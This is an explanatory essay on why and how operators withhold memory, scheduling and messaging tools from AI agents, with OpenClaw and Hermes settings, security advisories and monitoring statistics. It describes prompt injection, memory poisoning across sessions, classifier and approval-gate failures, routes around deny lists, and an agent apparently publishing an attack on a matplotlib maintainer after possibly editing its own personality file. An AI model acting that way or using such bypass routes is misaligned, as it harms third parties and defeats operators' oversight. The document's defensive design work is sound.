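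A fixed list of recipients removes the delay for routine messages and prevents the agent from writing to strangers. The baker could let it confirm deliveries with the mill at any hour. But the list doesn't control what the agent writes, so an order for sixty sacks instead of forty would still go out in her name. It also offers limited protection for private data if the mill forwards the email or the mill's own agent uses the contents elsewhere.

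A looser rule lets an agent reply to anyone who writes first, as AI Village does. That would have prevented the email to Pike, but it wouldn't have protected the owners of Ash and Jarvis, because in both cases the tester started the conversation and the agent disclosed the data in its replies. The attack in *UDora* also began with an incoming email. A rule against unsolicited messages mainly protects strangers, whereas protecting the user's data requires limits on what the agent can read or put in a reply.

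Letting an agent send messages without review is the most useful design when replies are frequent, urgent and easy to correct. It also requires more precise instructions than a user might expect, because an agent may not assume, as a person would, that one reply to a message is enough. When the owners in *Agents of Chaos* told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering the same messages. They first asked it to keep track of its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread mail.

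### OpenClaw's defaults

By default, OpenClaw lets agents send messages almost freely. An agent with the message tool can write in conversations and on services other than the one where it received the request. OpenClaw's example is a browser chat session that sends a message to a Discord channel. The operator must already have configured that channel, and the service's own permissions still apply, but the agent doesn't need further consent from the operator to send the message.

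The `allowAcrossProviders` setting determines whether the agent may send messages through a different service, and `allowWithinProvider` determines whether it may write to a different conversation on the same service. Both are on by default, and upgrading an installation that has never set `allowAcrossProviders` turns it on. With both off, the message tool can act only in the current conversation. Operators can apply these settings to a single agent, so the baker could confine an agent that talks to customers while letting her personal assistant write elsewhere.

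Restricting a customer-facing agent to messages in the current conversation is sensible, though it makes the agent moderately less useful. The agent can answer a question about opening hours, but it can't alert the baker in another chat that a customer has an allergy. It still sends its answers without review, so the settings don't stop it from revealing private information to a customer who persuades it to do so in that conversation.

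The settings cover sending, replying, editing, deleting and starting threads through the message tool. They don't restrict what the agent can read or cover commands that run outside any conversation. They also don't replace limits on files and the command line, so an agent with a command line may have another way to send messages.

Messages between agents have separate controls. By default, agents on the same OpenClaw installation can message each other, and the session tools can reach other agents' conversations. An operator can limit which conversations those tools reach and list which agents a particular agent may send requests to. An agent with permission to send can then make a request and receive the reply, but can't read the other agent's history. For example, the baker's inbox agent could ask a separate bookkeeping agent whether an invoice was paid without being able to search all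 of the bookkeeping agent's past work. The bookkeeping agent would still be reading a message that a stranger's email might have influenced.

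## Why the tools are withheld whatever the task

Drafts, recipient lists and hourly caps all limit how an agent uses a tool. The fixed denial removes the tool, even when the task plainly needs it. The argument for doing this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Much of the harm that these tools can do falls outside the task.
2. A description of the task can't reliably show whether it is safe to grant them.
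3. The agent, or somebody attacking it, can influence what the task seems to need.
4. Later runs inherit the result.
5. The operator, who configures the agent, should therefore decide in advance whether it gets these tools, whatever the task turns out to be.

### Testing the premises

The harm falls outside the task partly by definition, since designers single out these tools because their effects outlast the task. How often the harm occurs is an empirical question. The thank-you emails from AI Village and the planted tasks that Nanobot's agents kept carrying out show that it can occur, but neither gives a rate for ordinary use. The harm can also fall within the task when the task is to correspond with people. If the baker asks her agent to answer a complaint and it insults the customer, it has failed at the task.

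The claim that a task description can't show whether a memory tool is safe is mostly conceptual. "Summarise my inbox" is the same request whether every message is harmless or one contains a planted instruction. The tool's safety depends on what the agent will read, which the user doesn't know when writing the request.

Some evidence also suggests that it is hard to work out what a request permits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature of the company's coding agent in which a second model, called a classifier, decides whether risky actions may go ahead. The classifier reads everything the user has typed and every tool call the agent has made. It still let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something dangerous that its user hadn't authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous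 but had treated something the user said as permission. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't cover overwriting the project's history. The sample is small, but a program that chose tools from the task description alone would have even less information than the classifier did.

Some task descriptions are clear, though. "Remind me at five to take the loaves out" calls for one job that runs once. The premise is convincing for open-ended tasks but much less so for narrow ones.

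Experiments with planted text strongly support the claim that an agent or an attacker can influence what a task seems to need. This can also happen without an attacker. When an agent delegates work to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of a user's message, so the work appears fully authorised to a classifier monitoring the subagent. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the moment of delegation, while it is still recognisable as the agent's own choice. But the claim is only a reason to choose the tools before the run, and doesn't justify making the same choice for every task. If the baker picks the tools for each task herself before the run starts, nothing the agent reads that morning can change her choice.

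Later runs inherit what an agent writes to memory or schedules because the software is built that way. How much this matters varies with the design. In tests by Dash and colleagues, planted content in memory affected later sessions far more often on Hermes than on OpenClaw. A message affects later runs only if somebody replies.

Even if all four premises are true, they establish only who should decide and when. An operator could still decide in advance to grant every tool. To justify a denial, the argument also needs the premise that withholding the tool prevents more harm than it causes. This is almost certainly true for a subagent that spends ten minutes searching a tender document, but probably false for an agent that answers a shop's customers. That explains why designers apply the rule to some agents and not to others.

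### A loop that uses all three tools

The tools can do more damage together than separately. Suppose the baker orders forty sacks of flour a week. On Monday, the mill sends its customers a circular offering deliveries of up to sixty sacks. The agent misreads it and saves a note that her weekly order is sixty. It also schedules a job for Wednesday to confirm the order before the mill's deadline.

On Wednesday, the job starts a fresh run with the note in its prompt. The agent emails the mill to ask it to confirm this week's delivery of sixty sacks. The clerk assumes that the baker has raised her order and replies, "Confirmed, sixty sacks." In Thursday's morning run, the agent reads the reply and saves a second note that the mill has confirmed the order. Sixty sacks arrive on Saturday.

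The error now looks better supported than it did on Monday. Two notes agree, and a person has put the figure in writing. But the clerk only repeated a number the agent had supplied. If the baker checks the notes against her mailbox, she will find the clerk's reply and may conclude that the notes are right. To find the mistake, she has to go back to the circular or an old invoice.

The table shows what happens if she had withheld one of the tools, or all of them.

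| Tool withheld | What can still happen | What doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The job's stored prompt carries the figure to Wednesday, and the clerk's reply stays in the mailbox | No note puts the figure into every later run |
| Scheduling | The baker's own seven o'clock run loads the note and can email the mill | The extra run on Wednesday |
| Messaging | The Wednesday run repeats the figure in its report and may save it again | The mill receives no false order and can't appear to confirm one |
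| All three | Monday's summary gives the wrong figure | Tuesday's run starts without it |

Withholding only the scheduling tool does the least, because the baker already has a run every morning. Withholding the messaging tool prevents the delivery and gives her a chance to notice the figure in a report. Withholding the memory tool helps less than one might expect, because an agent with the scheduling tool can save any sentence in a job's stored prompt, and an agent that can email the mailbox it reads can leave itself notes there. Each tool can partly replace another, which is an argument for treating them as a group.

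Without the three tools, the agent may misread the circular again on Tuesday if the circular is still in the inbox, but this would be a new mistake, made while reading the original text.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent with all three powers apparently published an attack on a stranger, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to the library. Shambaugh recognised the proposal as AI-generated and closed it. The account responded with a link to a blog post about him. The post accused him of gatekeeping and complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About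 AI Generated Article*. An apology later appeared on the same blog.

The fullest account is The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts by Shambaugh that also quotes the agent's operator. The operator let the agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, run for another six days before coming forward anonymously. They said they had set it up on OpenClaw as a social experiment, to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not reach the operator's personal data.

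Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. The agent reads this file at the start of every session, so an edit to it affects every later session. The operator's copy contained the instructions "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down", and ended with a statement that the file was the agent's to change.

The evidence for each of the agent's powers varies in strength.

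| Power | Public evidence | Operator's account | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing its personality file | OpenClaw's default file invites edits, and the agent posted a copy that matches the operator's except for some missing lines at the end | The operator doesn't know when some of the combative lines appeared | Whether the agent wrote those lines, and whether they led to the attack |
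| Scheduling its own work | The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared 8 hours in | The operator told the agent to create cron reminders for almost everything and manage them itself | Whether the attack came from a scheduled run |
| Publishing | The account posted the attack and linked to it | The operator told the agent to blog frequently, and didn't review this post first | Whether anybody told the agent to write it |

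The activity data come from Shambaugh's analysis of the account's public record on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work. When he published it on The Shamblog, he considered it good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but he couldn't say whether the operator had directed the attack. The operator's later statement doesn't settle the question, because nobody can verify it. In it, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the context suggests that they left out a "not".

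Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. In the 75% case, the operator may have written a combative personality file, or the agent may have made the file combative through its own edits. Misspelt lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest a human author, while other lines read like AI writing. Shambaugh thinks the most likely explanation is somewhere in between.

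A ban on unreviewed messages would have held the post until the operator read it. That might not have been enough, since the operator's usual answer when the agent reported a comment was "you respond, dont ask me". Making the personality file read-only would have stopped the agent from editing it, but would have changed nothing if the operator wrote the file. Withholding the scheduling tool would have done little, because the operator wanted the agent to work around the clock and could have set up the same jobs.

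Withholding a tool labelled "messages" would also have failed, because the agent published its blog through the same GitHub command-line program it used to submit code. A code proposal is also a message to the people who must review it. An operator who wanted an unsupervised contributor could have followed the rule only by giving up most of the project.

### Deciding per task, or undoing the damage

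The simplest alternative to always denying these tools is for a person to grant them for each task before it starts. This keeps the agent useful and prevents an attacker from influencing the decision. It works best for single requests and protects the baker least on her seven o'clock run, which she also watches least. That run is one task that repeats indefinitely, so a grant that takes her a minute to make could remain in force for years.

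Rate limits prevent floods of jobs or messages, but one false order can still be expensive. Limits wouldn't have stopped the loop over the flour order, which needed only two notes, one job and one email in a week, well within any cap that a useful agent could work under.

Rollback means restoring an earlier version of whatever the agent changed. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project folder without consulting the classifier, because people can review those edits in version control, which records every change to the code. Notes and job lists could be kept in version control too. But somebody has to notice the error first, and rollback can't unsend an email. If the baker restored Sunday's notes after the delivery, the clerk's confirmation would still be in her mailbox, where the agent could read it on its next run and write the false note again.

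Another approach is to restrict only the most persistent kinds of memory. *Freedom and Constraints of Autonomous Agents*, by Shimo, reports on three weeks with an agent built on a small model. Shimo allows automatic changes to a store of general knowledge, because the model consults it only for reference and old entries lose weight with time. A change to the agent's identity or rules applies to every session and doesn't fade, so a person has to approve it. Under this scheme, MJ Rathbun could have changed SOUL.md only with a person's approval.

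The distinction is useful, but Shimo's claim that wrong entries fade naturally is too optimistic, because an entry the agent keeps using may never fade. The note about sixty sacks would also count as general knowledge, so Shimo's agent could save it without approval.

### Approval gates and the habit of approving

LenserFight's *Agent Boundaries*, the documentation for an agent platform, describes approval gates for schedule changes, to prevent "self-extending or self-delaying automation", and for messages to outsiders. The platform also discards anything a failed run tried to save to memory. That rule wouldn't discard the flour note, because Monday's run finished successfully. The documentation is also inconsistent about memory. It says a person must always approve memory writes, but its table of defaults lists them as automatically approved for agents with full autonomy.

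Approval gates depend on people reading what they approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

A controlled test gives clearer evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught only six that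 it missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and might have read more carefully if they'd had something to lose. But the drop over the course of a session is what one would expect if they had stopped reading.

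Users do review some requests more carefully than others. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. An agent proposes a lasting note or a new job far less often than it runs a command, so users might review those proposals as carefully as they review plans. But a false note such as "The weekly order is sixty sacks" doesn't look dangerous the way a command to delete a folder does, so the baker could read it carefully and still approve it.

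A classifier would have a different problem with that note, because it could see that the agent is trying to save the number sixty but not the circular the number came from. Anthropic hides everything the agent's tools return from the classifier to keep planted instructions away from it. The classifier is also much better at judging whether an action is dangerous or authorised than whether a statement is true.

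Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. By default, the classifier also blocks attempts to install cron jobs or change the agent's own permissions, unless an exception or the user's stated intent allows them.

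### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Other rules restrict combinations of capabilities instead of single tools. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can plant an instruction that makes such an agent read the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the attack. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of such attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web application security.

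Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stealing data to other harmful actions. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or the designer must find another reliable way to check its actions. The baker's morning summary has A and B, so she can give it C if she approves each email before it goes out or limits it to recipients she trusts. In practice, this is close to how the fixed denial handles messages. The table shows runs for which the rules lead to different results.

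| Run | Trifecta and Rule of Two | Fixed denial |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the baker's mail and saves notes, but sends nothing | Allowed, unless saving a note counts as changing state | No saving |
| Reads strangers' text and posts in public, without private data | Allowed | No posting |
| Reads only her own accounts and emails the mill | Allowed | No sending |
| Reads her mail and browses the open web, without any of the withheld tools | Refused, or allowed with supervision under Meta's rule | Allowed |

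Even under the fixed denial, an agent without a messaging tool can leak her mail through a web request, as the last row shows. The second row describes MJ Rathbun, if the operator's account of the isolated machine is true. That agent had A and C but no private data, so it complied with both combination rules and still harmed somebody. Those rules are meant to prevent attacks on the user, and Meta says its rule doesn't cover an agent's mistakes or the spread of spam.

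The Rule of Two also applies to one session at a time. A commentary with the same title, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state, and argues that this would be crucial for agents with a persistent scratch pad. If internal state doesn't count, two sessions can each follow the rule and together complete an attack. The morning run reads untrusted mail and private files but can't send anything, so it complies. It saves a note containing an attacker's instruction. The afternoon run reads only the baker's own records and emails suppliers, so it also complies. But it loads the note, so the attacker's instruction is now in a run that can read private data and send it out.

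A designer could close this gap by treating every note written during an untrusted session as untrusted input. The afternoon run would then have all three properties and need supervision. Forbidding the morning run to write the note also closes the gap and is easier to enforce. The combination rules and the fixed denial therefore work better together than either does alone, though they also impose more restrictions.

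### Lost usefulness

An obvious objection is that a personal agent needs these tools to be useful. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, an OpenClaw user describes an agent that sends a briefing every morning and nudges the user about work twice a week. A chatbot that waits for questions can't do this. Interruptions also slow work down. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode in its business plans submit about 25% more code changes for review, although these users may differ from others in ways unrelated to the feature.

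The user can schedule the briefing and the surrounding software can deliver it, which partly answers the objection. But she loses an agent that adapts, for example by moving the briefing when she goes on holiday or by remembering which items she skips. That loss hardly matters for most subagents, but adapting may be most of a personal assistant's appeal, which is a good reason not to apply the rule to every agent.

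Agents that exist to send reminders or answer letters are a harder case. Many reminders don't need an agent. Nous Research's *Script-Only Cron Jobs* describes a Hermes feature that runs a fixed script on a timer and sends its output to a chat without calling a model. The baker could use it to remind her about the loaves. It wouldn't help if the agent had to read her mail to work out what to remind her about, though the agent could suggest reminders for her to set.

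An agent that answers a bakery's customers at night has to send messages unattended, so denying it that power is the wrong safeguard. The designer has to limit the damage in another way. The agent could answer questions about opening hours without access to the baker's mailbox, orders or accounts. It might still give a wrong answer, but it would have no private information to reveal. It could also do without memory and scheduling, which such questions don't require.

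### Stronger models

Another objection is that better models will make it unnecessary to withhold these tools. There is evidence of progress against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Even without auto mode's protections, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with its own automatic review and 19.03% with full access, so the risk depends heavily on which model an operator chooses.

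Zero successes in 720 attempts don't prove that the risk is zero. If the attempts were all independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, by the usual statistical standard. If the ten attempts at each scenario were near copies, the limit would be closer to 4%. The evaluators had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who adapted them to the newer models might do better, as happened with Kimi K2.6 in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues.

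A model that resists attacks can also still make mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models that withstood every attack in auto mode, lost more than half of what it had gained from memory when Zhang and colleagues had it manage its own notes through 400 updates. The baker's agent in the flour example misread a circular without being attacked. A stronger model would do that less often, but the mistaken note would last just as long.

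The objection does show that the denial should be open to revision. Meta presents the Rule of Two as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An operator could similarly lift the denial for memory once, for example, notes stay accurate over hundreds of updates and attacks still fail after someone adapts them to the model.

### Work and risk passed to people

Withholding the tools also gives people more to do, and they make mistakes too. If the baker keeps the notes herself, she may misread the circular just as the agent did. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, but the figures don't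 support the idea that a person's approval is always safer.

People also avoid safeguards that slow them down. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point turned off permission checks or set the program to stop prompting them about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An operator who finds a denial too inconvenient can remove it just as easily. This is another reason to concentrate the denials on subagents and scheduled runs, whose users are unlikely to miss the tools.

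The baker does have some advantages over her agent, since she remembers how much flour she ordered and can see how much is in the storeroom. Writing a note herself may also make her think about it more than clicking "approve" would, although Anthropic's study didn't test this. The amount of reviewing also matters. She can manage three proposed notes on a Sunday evening, but the testers who missed most of the dangerous commands had dozens of prompts to get through.

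## How the denial is built and where it leaks

To enforce her decision that her inbox agent may not save notes, the baker can write "never save anything to memory" in its prompt or have software make saving impossible. The software can block saving when it creates the agent, when it lists the available tools for the model, when the model requests a tool call, or when the call is about to change something.

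### Where software can stop a tool

The program that creates an agent can disable a tool by leaving out something the tool needs to work. *Delegate Tool* (2026), a copy of the code that starts subagents in version 2026.3.23 of Hermes, does this with the tool for asking the user a question. It creates each subagent without the function that delivers questions to the user, so the tool would not work if a subagent called it.

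The program can also leave a tool out of the descriptions it sends to the model. A model usually requests only tools described to it, but it can output any name, and planted text can mention other tools by name. The program therefore also needs to refuse any call to the omitted tool.

A refusal at the time of the call can depend on more than the tool's name. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, people who chat with an agent but don't own it can't use its scheduling tool, whatever the configuration. A rule like that works only if the program checks who is asking. Checking at the time of the call also allows finer distinctions, such as letting a command read a list but not delete from it.

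The operating system is the last place to stop the tool. If the baker makes the memory folder read-only, a write fails whether it comes from the memory tool, a text editor or a script. This barrier is the hardest to get around, but it is also the crudest. File permissions allow or block all notes, whether true or false, and the baker can't stop email by cutting off the internet if the agent needs it for its work.

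An instruction in the prompt is weaker than any of these because the model has to apply it while reading text from strangers in the same prompt. OpenClaw calls such instructions "soft guidance" and relies on tool policy, approvals, isolation and lists of permitted senders for enforcement. Suppose, for illustration, that a model obeys the instruction in 199 runs out of 200. The probability that it disobeys at least once in a year of nightly runs is 1 − 0.995³⁶⁵, or about 84%. An attacker can also raise the failure rate by rewording the attack, as happened with Kimi K2.6, but rewording can't restore a tool that the program has removed.

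The instruction is still worth including because it can direct the agent to put a suggested note in its report instead of wasting calls on a tool it doesn't have.

### What Hermes's subagents lose

A Hermes subagent inherits the tools of the agent that started it, except for a few that Nous Research blocks "even when the parent has them". The table compares the tools blocked in the March code with those listed as blocked in the current documentation.

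| Tool | Documented reason for blocking it | Version 2026.3.23 | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `memory` | Subagents would write to shared memory | Blocked | Blocked |
| `send_message` | Messages have effects on other platforms | Blocked | Blocked |
| `cronjob` | Subagents would schedule work in the parent's name | Not on the list | Blocked |
| `delegate_task` | Subagents could start further subagents without end | Blocked | Blocked by default |
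| `clarify` | Subagents can't interact with the user | Blocked | Blocked |
| `execute_code` | Subagents should reason step by step, not write scripts | Blocked | Allowed, for repetitive work |

None of these reasons depends on the task. Whether a subagent reads a tender document or repairs software, it shares its parent's memory, and any job it scheduled would look like the parent's own. An operator can let subagents start their own subagents, but Nous Research's *Delegation & Parallel Work* specifies that even these keep the blocks on memory, messages, scheduling and questions. Nous Research also disables the scheduling tool in scheduled runs.

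Adding the scheduling tool to the list of blocked tools closed a gap, because nothing in the March file prevented a subagent from inheriting it. Removing code execution from the list made subagents more efficient but weakened the denial, because a script can do things that the other blocks are meant to prevent. A Chinese translation of the documentation from Nous Research still lists code execution as blocked, so it is safer for an operator to check the installed version than to trust a manual.

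The March code also shows how a denial can differ from its description. It lists tools that subagents "must never have access to", including messaging. But the function that removes tools before a subagent is created removes them by group, and it covers only the groups for delegation, questions, memory and code execution, not messaging. Another part of Hermes may have removed the messaging tool, so the file doesn't prove that subagents could send messages.

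In that version, the parent could also choose a subagent's tool groups. The function removed the blocked groups from the parent's choice but didn't check whether the parent had the remaining ones. If the baker had turned off web access for her agent, the agent might have requested a subagent that had it. Nous Research has since removed the option so that a model can't give a subagent powers the parent lacks.

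Hermes normally ends a subagent's background processes when the subagent ends. If Ash had been a subagent, this would have stopped the two endless scripts it left running in *Agents of Chaos*. But before it ends, a subagent can transfer as many as three running processes to its parent, with a sentence explaining what each is for. The parent then has to decide whether they should continue.

The same thing can happen with information. A subagent can't save a false price to memory, but it can put the price in its summary, and the parent, which still has a memory tool, can save it. A parent can reduce this risk by requiring a fixed format, such as one number and one date, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. Hermes checks the answer against the format and gives the subagent one chance to correct it. If the second answer also fails, Hermes marks it as invalid but still passes the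 raw text to the parent, to avoid wasting an hour's work. The format check is therefore not a security barrier. To make it one, a designer could have the program discard the invalid answer or have a person read it first.

### Deny lists and exceptions to them

For an agent that reads untrusted content, OpenClaw recommends this setting:

```json5
{ tools: { deny: ["gateway", "cron", "sessions_spawn", "sessions_send"] } }
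```

The `cron` tool schedules jobs, `sessions_spawn` starts other agents, and `sessions_send` puts a message into another agent's conversation. The `gateway` tool controls OpenClaw itself. It can read the configuration, which may contain secrets, and install updates.

The list omits memory, ordinary messaging and the `openclaw` tool, which agents use to request lasting configuration changes. Under OpenClaw's default permissions, the program makes any permitted change without asking anyone, but a run with restricted permissions has to wait for a person's approval. An operator who has denied `gateway` to protect the configuration should therefore also deny `openclaw` or restrict the run.

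A deny list is only as strong as the rules for overriding it. Those rules are unusually clear in Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers keep cloud services running. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes rules for the whole installation, for one custom agent and for one conversation. Only an administrator can set rules for the whole installation, and only those rules can deny a tool. Rules for an agent or a conversation can allow more tools, but they can't restore one that the administrator has denied. If the baker were the administrator and denied scheduling, Tom couldn't switch it back on for one busy Saturday.

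Approval rules get much less protection. When one rule requires approval for a tool and another allows the tool, it runs without approval, and any user can add an allow rule to a conversation. In Autonomous mode, the program grants approval requests automatically. An administrator who wants to keep a tool from an agent therefore has to deny it.

Administrators can make exceptions to the denial by adding hooks, which are scripts or language models that check each call before the other rules apply. If a hook allows a call, the call runs despite the denial. Microsoft logs every override, and only administrators can create hooks. But an administrator who uses a language model as a hook lets a model's judgement override a fixed rule, which the denial was meant to prevent.

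### Other routes to the same effect

Denying a tool by name blocks that tool, but an agent may be able to get the same effect through a general tool for files, commands or the web. Microsoft's rules for command-line tools, for example, cover several kinds of command but not Python. If an administrator denies deletion commands, the agent can still delete things with a Python script until the administrator adds a rule for Python.

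*Tools invoke API* similarly warns that denying the tools that write and edit files doesn't make a command line read-only. OpenClaw's security audit checks whether an operator has made this mistake by denying the file tools but leaving commands available without isolation.

The table is a checklist for operators.

| Denied effect | What else to check | Matching control |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a note | File and command tools that can reach any text a later run loads | Make those folders read-only or invisible, and start each run with an empty working folder |
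| Scheduling work | Access to the agent's job list or the computer's own scheduler, and processes that outlive the run | Use an account with no access to either scheduler, and end every process with the run |
| Sending a message | Commands, browsers and web tools that can reach mail, chat or public sites | Allow connections only to listed sites, and keep passwords and access keys away from the agent |
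| Starting another agent | Agents with fewer restrictions that it can start or write to | Deny both tools, and make every child inherit its parent's limits |
| Changing its own permissions | Configuration files and tools that edit them | Keep the configuration outside the agent's environment |

Later runs load more than the memory file. Hermes subagents also get a project's instruction files, so a coding agent without a memory tool could leave a lasting instruction by editing one of those files as part of its work. OpenClaw agents also use skills, which are folders of instructions for particular jobs, and changes to a skill take effect on the agent's next turn. OpenClaw advises operators to treat these folders as trusted code and limit who can modify them.

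Hermes stores its jobs in a file called `jobs.json`. This file needs the same protection as the memory folder, because an agent that can write to it could still schedule work. Nous Research, which makes Hermes, also provides a command that lets scripts post directly to Telegram, Discord or Slack, for example so that a backup program can report a failure. A subagent with a command line might be able to use this command even though Hermes has removed the subagent's messaging tool. Keeping the chat service's access keys out of the subagent's environment would close this route, as would blocking connections to the service.

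Operating-system controls also block useful work. A list of permitted sites prevents a research agent from following a promising link to a site that isn't on it, and a coding agent can't do its job in a project that it can only read. An operator can reduce these problems by protecting only particular files. For example, a coding agent could edit the program while the project's instruction file stays read-only.

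### An entrance without the deny list

If a program accepts requests by several routes, denying a tool on one doesn't block it on the others. Requests to OpenClaw's agents pass through a program called the Gateway. Most come from a chat, but the Gateway also accepts web requests that run a single tool without a model choosing it.

GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026), a March security advisory, reports that this entrance didn't deny the tools for starting and messaging agents by default, so somebody with a valid Gateway password or access key could create or take control of agent sessions through it. A second fault let programs that connected through a protocol called ACP approve risky requests with too little involvement from the user. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25115* (2026) adds that a partial word match could make a risky tool look safe.

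The advisory rates the problem 8.8 out of 10 for severity. An attacker needed a password, which kept out ordinary strangers, and the danger was greatest in installations that operators had misconfigured or exposed to the internet. OpenClaw fixed both faults in version 2026.2.14.

Even with the fix, OpenClaw version 2026.2.20 blocked only four tools at this entrance, and the scheduling tool wasn't one of them. Whether a caller could schedule a job still depended on the operator's other settings. By May, OpenClaw had added the scheduling tool to the blocked list, which now has twelve entries, including tools for running commands and changing files.

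Similar faults have appeared elsewhere in OpenClaw. GitLab's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026) describes how an isolated agent could start a second agent that was not isolated. GitLab's *GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf* (2026), from July, describes another local entry point that could skip its deny list when starting a session. A safer design would send every request through one check, however it arrived, and make each new agent inherit the limits of the agent that started it.

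Operators can make OpenClaw ask for approval before it runs a command during a chat, but the web entrance doesn't add that step. OpenClaw treats anyone with the password as a trusted operator and advises against exposing the entrance to the public internet. Trusting everyone who has the password is reasonable for a computer in the baker's office, but not if she gives the password to the mill so that its software can check an order.

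### A nightly research agent

Suppose the baker wants a report every morning on flour prices and food recalls. The agent has to read web pages that anyone might have written, and it works while she is asleep. It doesn't need her mail, her accounts or anything it learned the night before. This configuration uses OpenClaw's settings:

```json5
{
  agents: { entries: { research: {
    workspace: "~/.openclaw/workspace-research",
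    sandbox: { mode: "all", scope: "session", workspaceAccess: "none" },
    tools: {
      allow: ["read", "write", "web_search", "web_fetch"],
      deny: ["gateway", "openclaw", "cron", "sessions_spawn",
             "sessions_send", "message", "edit", "apply_patch",
             "exec", "process", "browser", "nodes"],
    },
  } } },
}
```

The agent may read its prompt, public web pages and the files in its own isolated folder. The baker uses the prompt to list the products she wants to follow. The setting `workspaceAccess: "none"` hides the agent's usual workspace, and `scope: "session"` separates one session's environment from the next. The agent may write working notes in the isolated folder and nowhere else.

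The agent returns a single reply with the prices, the recalls and a link for each claim. It lists anything worth remembering or checking again separately, as a suggestion. The baker creates the nightly job herself, and ordinary software saves the reply where she will see it. She should read the reply before another agent does, because an agent with a memory tool could save a planted claim from it to memory.

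The deny list blocks tools that the allow list already leaves out, in case she later allows a whole group of tools and forgets what it contains. Neither list controls which sites the agent visits, and the agent can send data out by putting it in a web address. This agent has almost nothing private to leak, but she could use a firewall or proxy to limit it to price bulletins and recall notices. The agent would then miss a new supplier's site until she added it.

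She can test the setup with harmless requests.

| Denied effect | Test request | What she should find |
|---|---|---|
| Saved note | "Remember the word *marzipan* for tomorrow" | Unchanged memory and instruction files, and no trace of the word in the next run's prompt or folder |
| New job | "Check this page again in ten minutes" | Unchanged job lists in OpenClaw and on the computer, no leftover process, and no new run after ten minutes |
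| Message | "Send the result to this address", using a spare address of her own | Nothing in that inbox and no connection to a mail or chat service |
| Other agents | "Ask another agent to finish this" | No new session and no new message in another agent's conversation |
| New permissions | "Turn on your messaging tool" | An unchanged configuration |

The tester should check the files, job lists and inbox, not the agent's answer. An agent may claim to have saved a note when it hasn't, or refuse a request that its software would have allowed. A refusal shows only how the model behaved that time. To confirm that the tests can detect a failure, the tester can repeat them with a disposable agent that has the tools. If that agent is asked to remember the word *marzipan* and the word doesn't turn up in its memory either, the test isn't working.

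A more direct test is to call the tools without going through the model. The web entrance can run a named tool under a particular agent's policy, and it returns error 404 if the policy doesn't allow that tool. The baker can test `edit` or `message` this way from her own computer. But the entrance also has its own deny list, which includes `cron` and the tools for starting and messaging agents, so an error for one of these wouldn't show that the research agent lacks it. For those tools, she needs to check the tool descriptions that the program sends to the model during a real run.

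The tests also need repeating after each upgrade, because a new version can change a default, as OpenClaw's did for messages to other services.

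## How people distil an agent's logs into lessons

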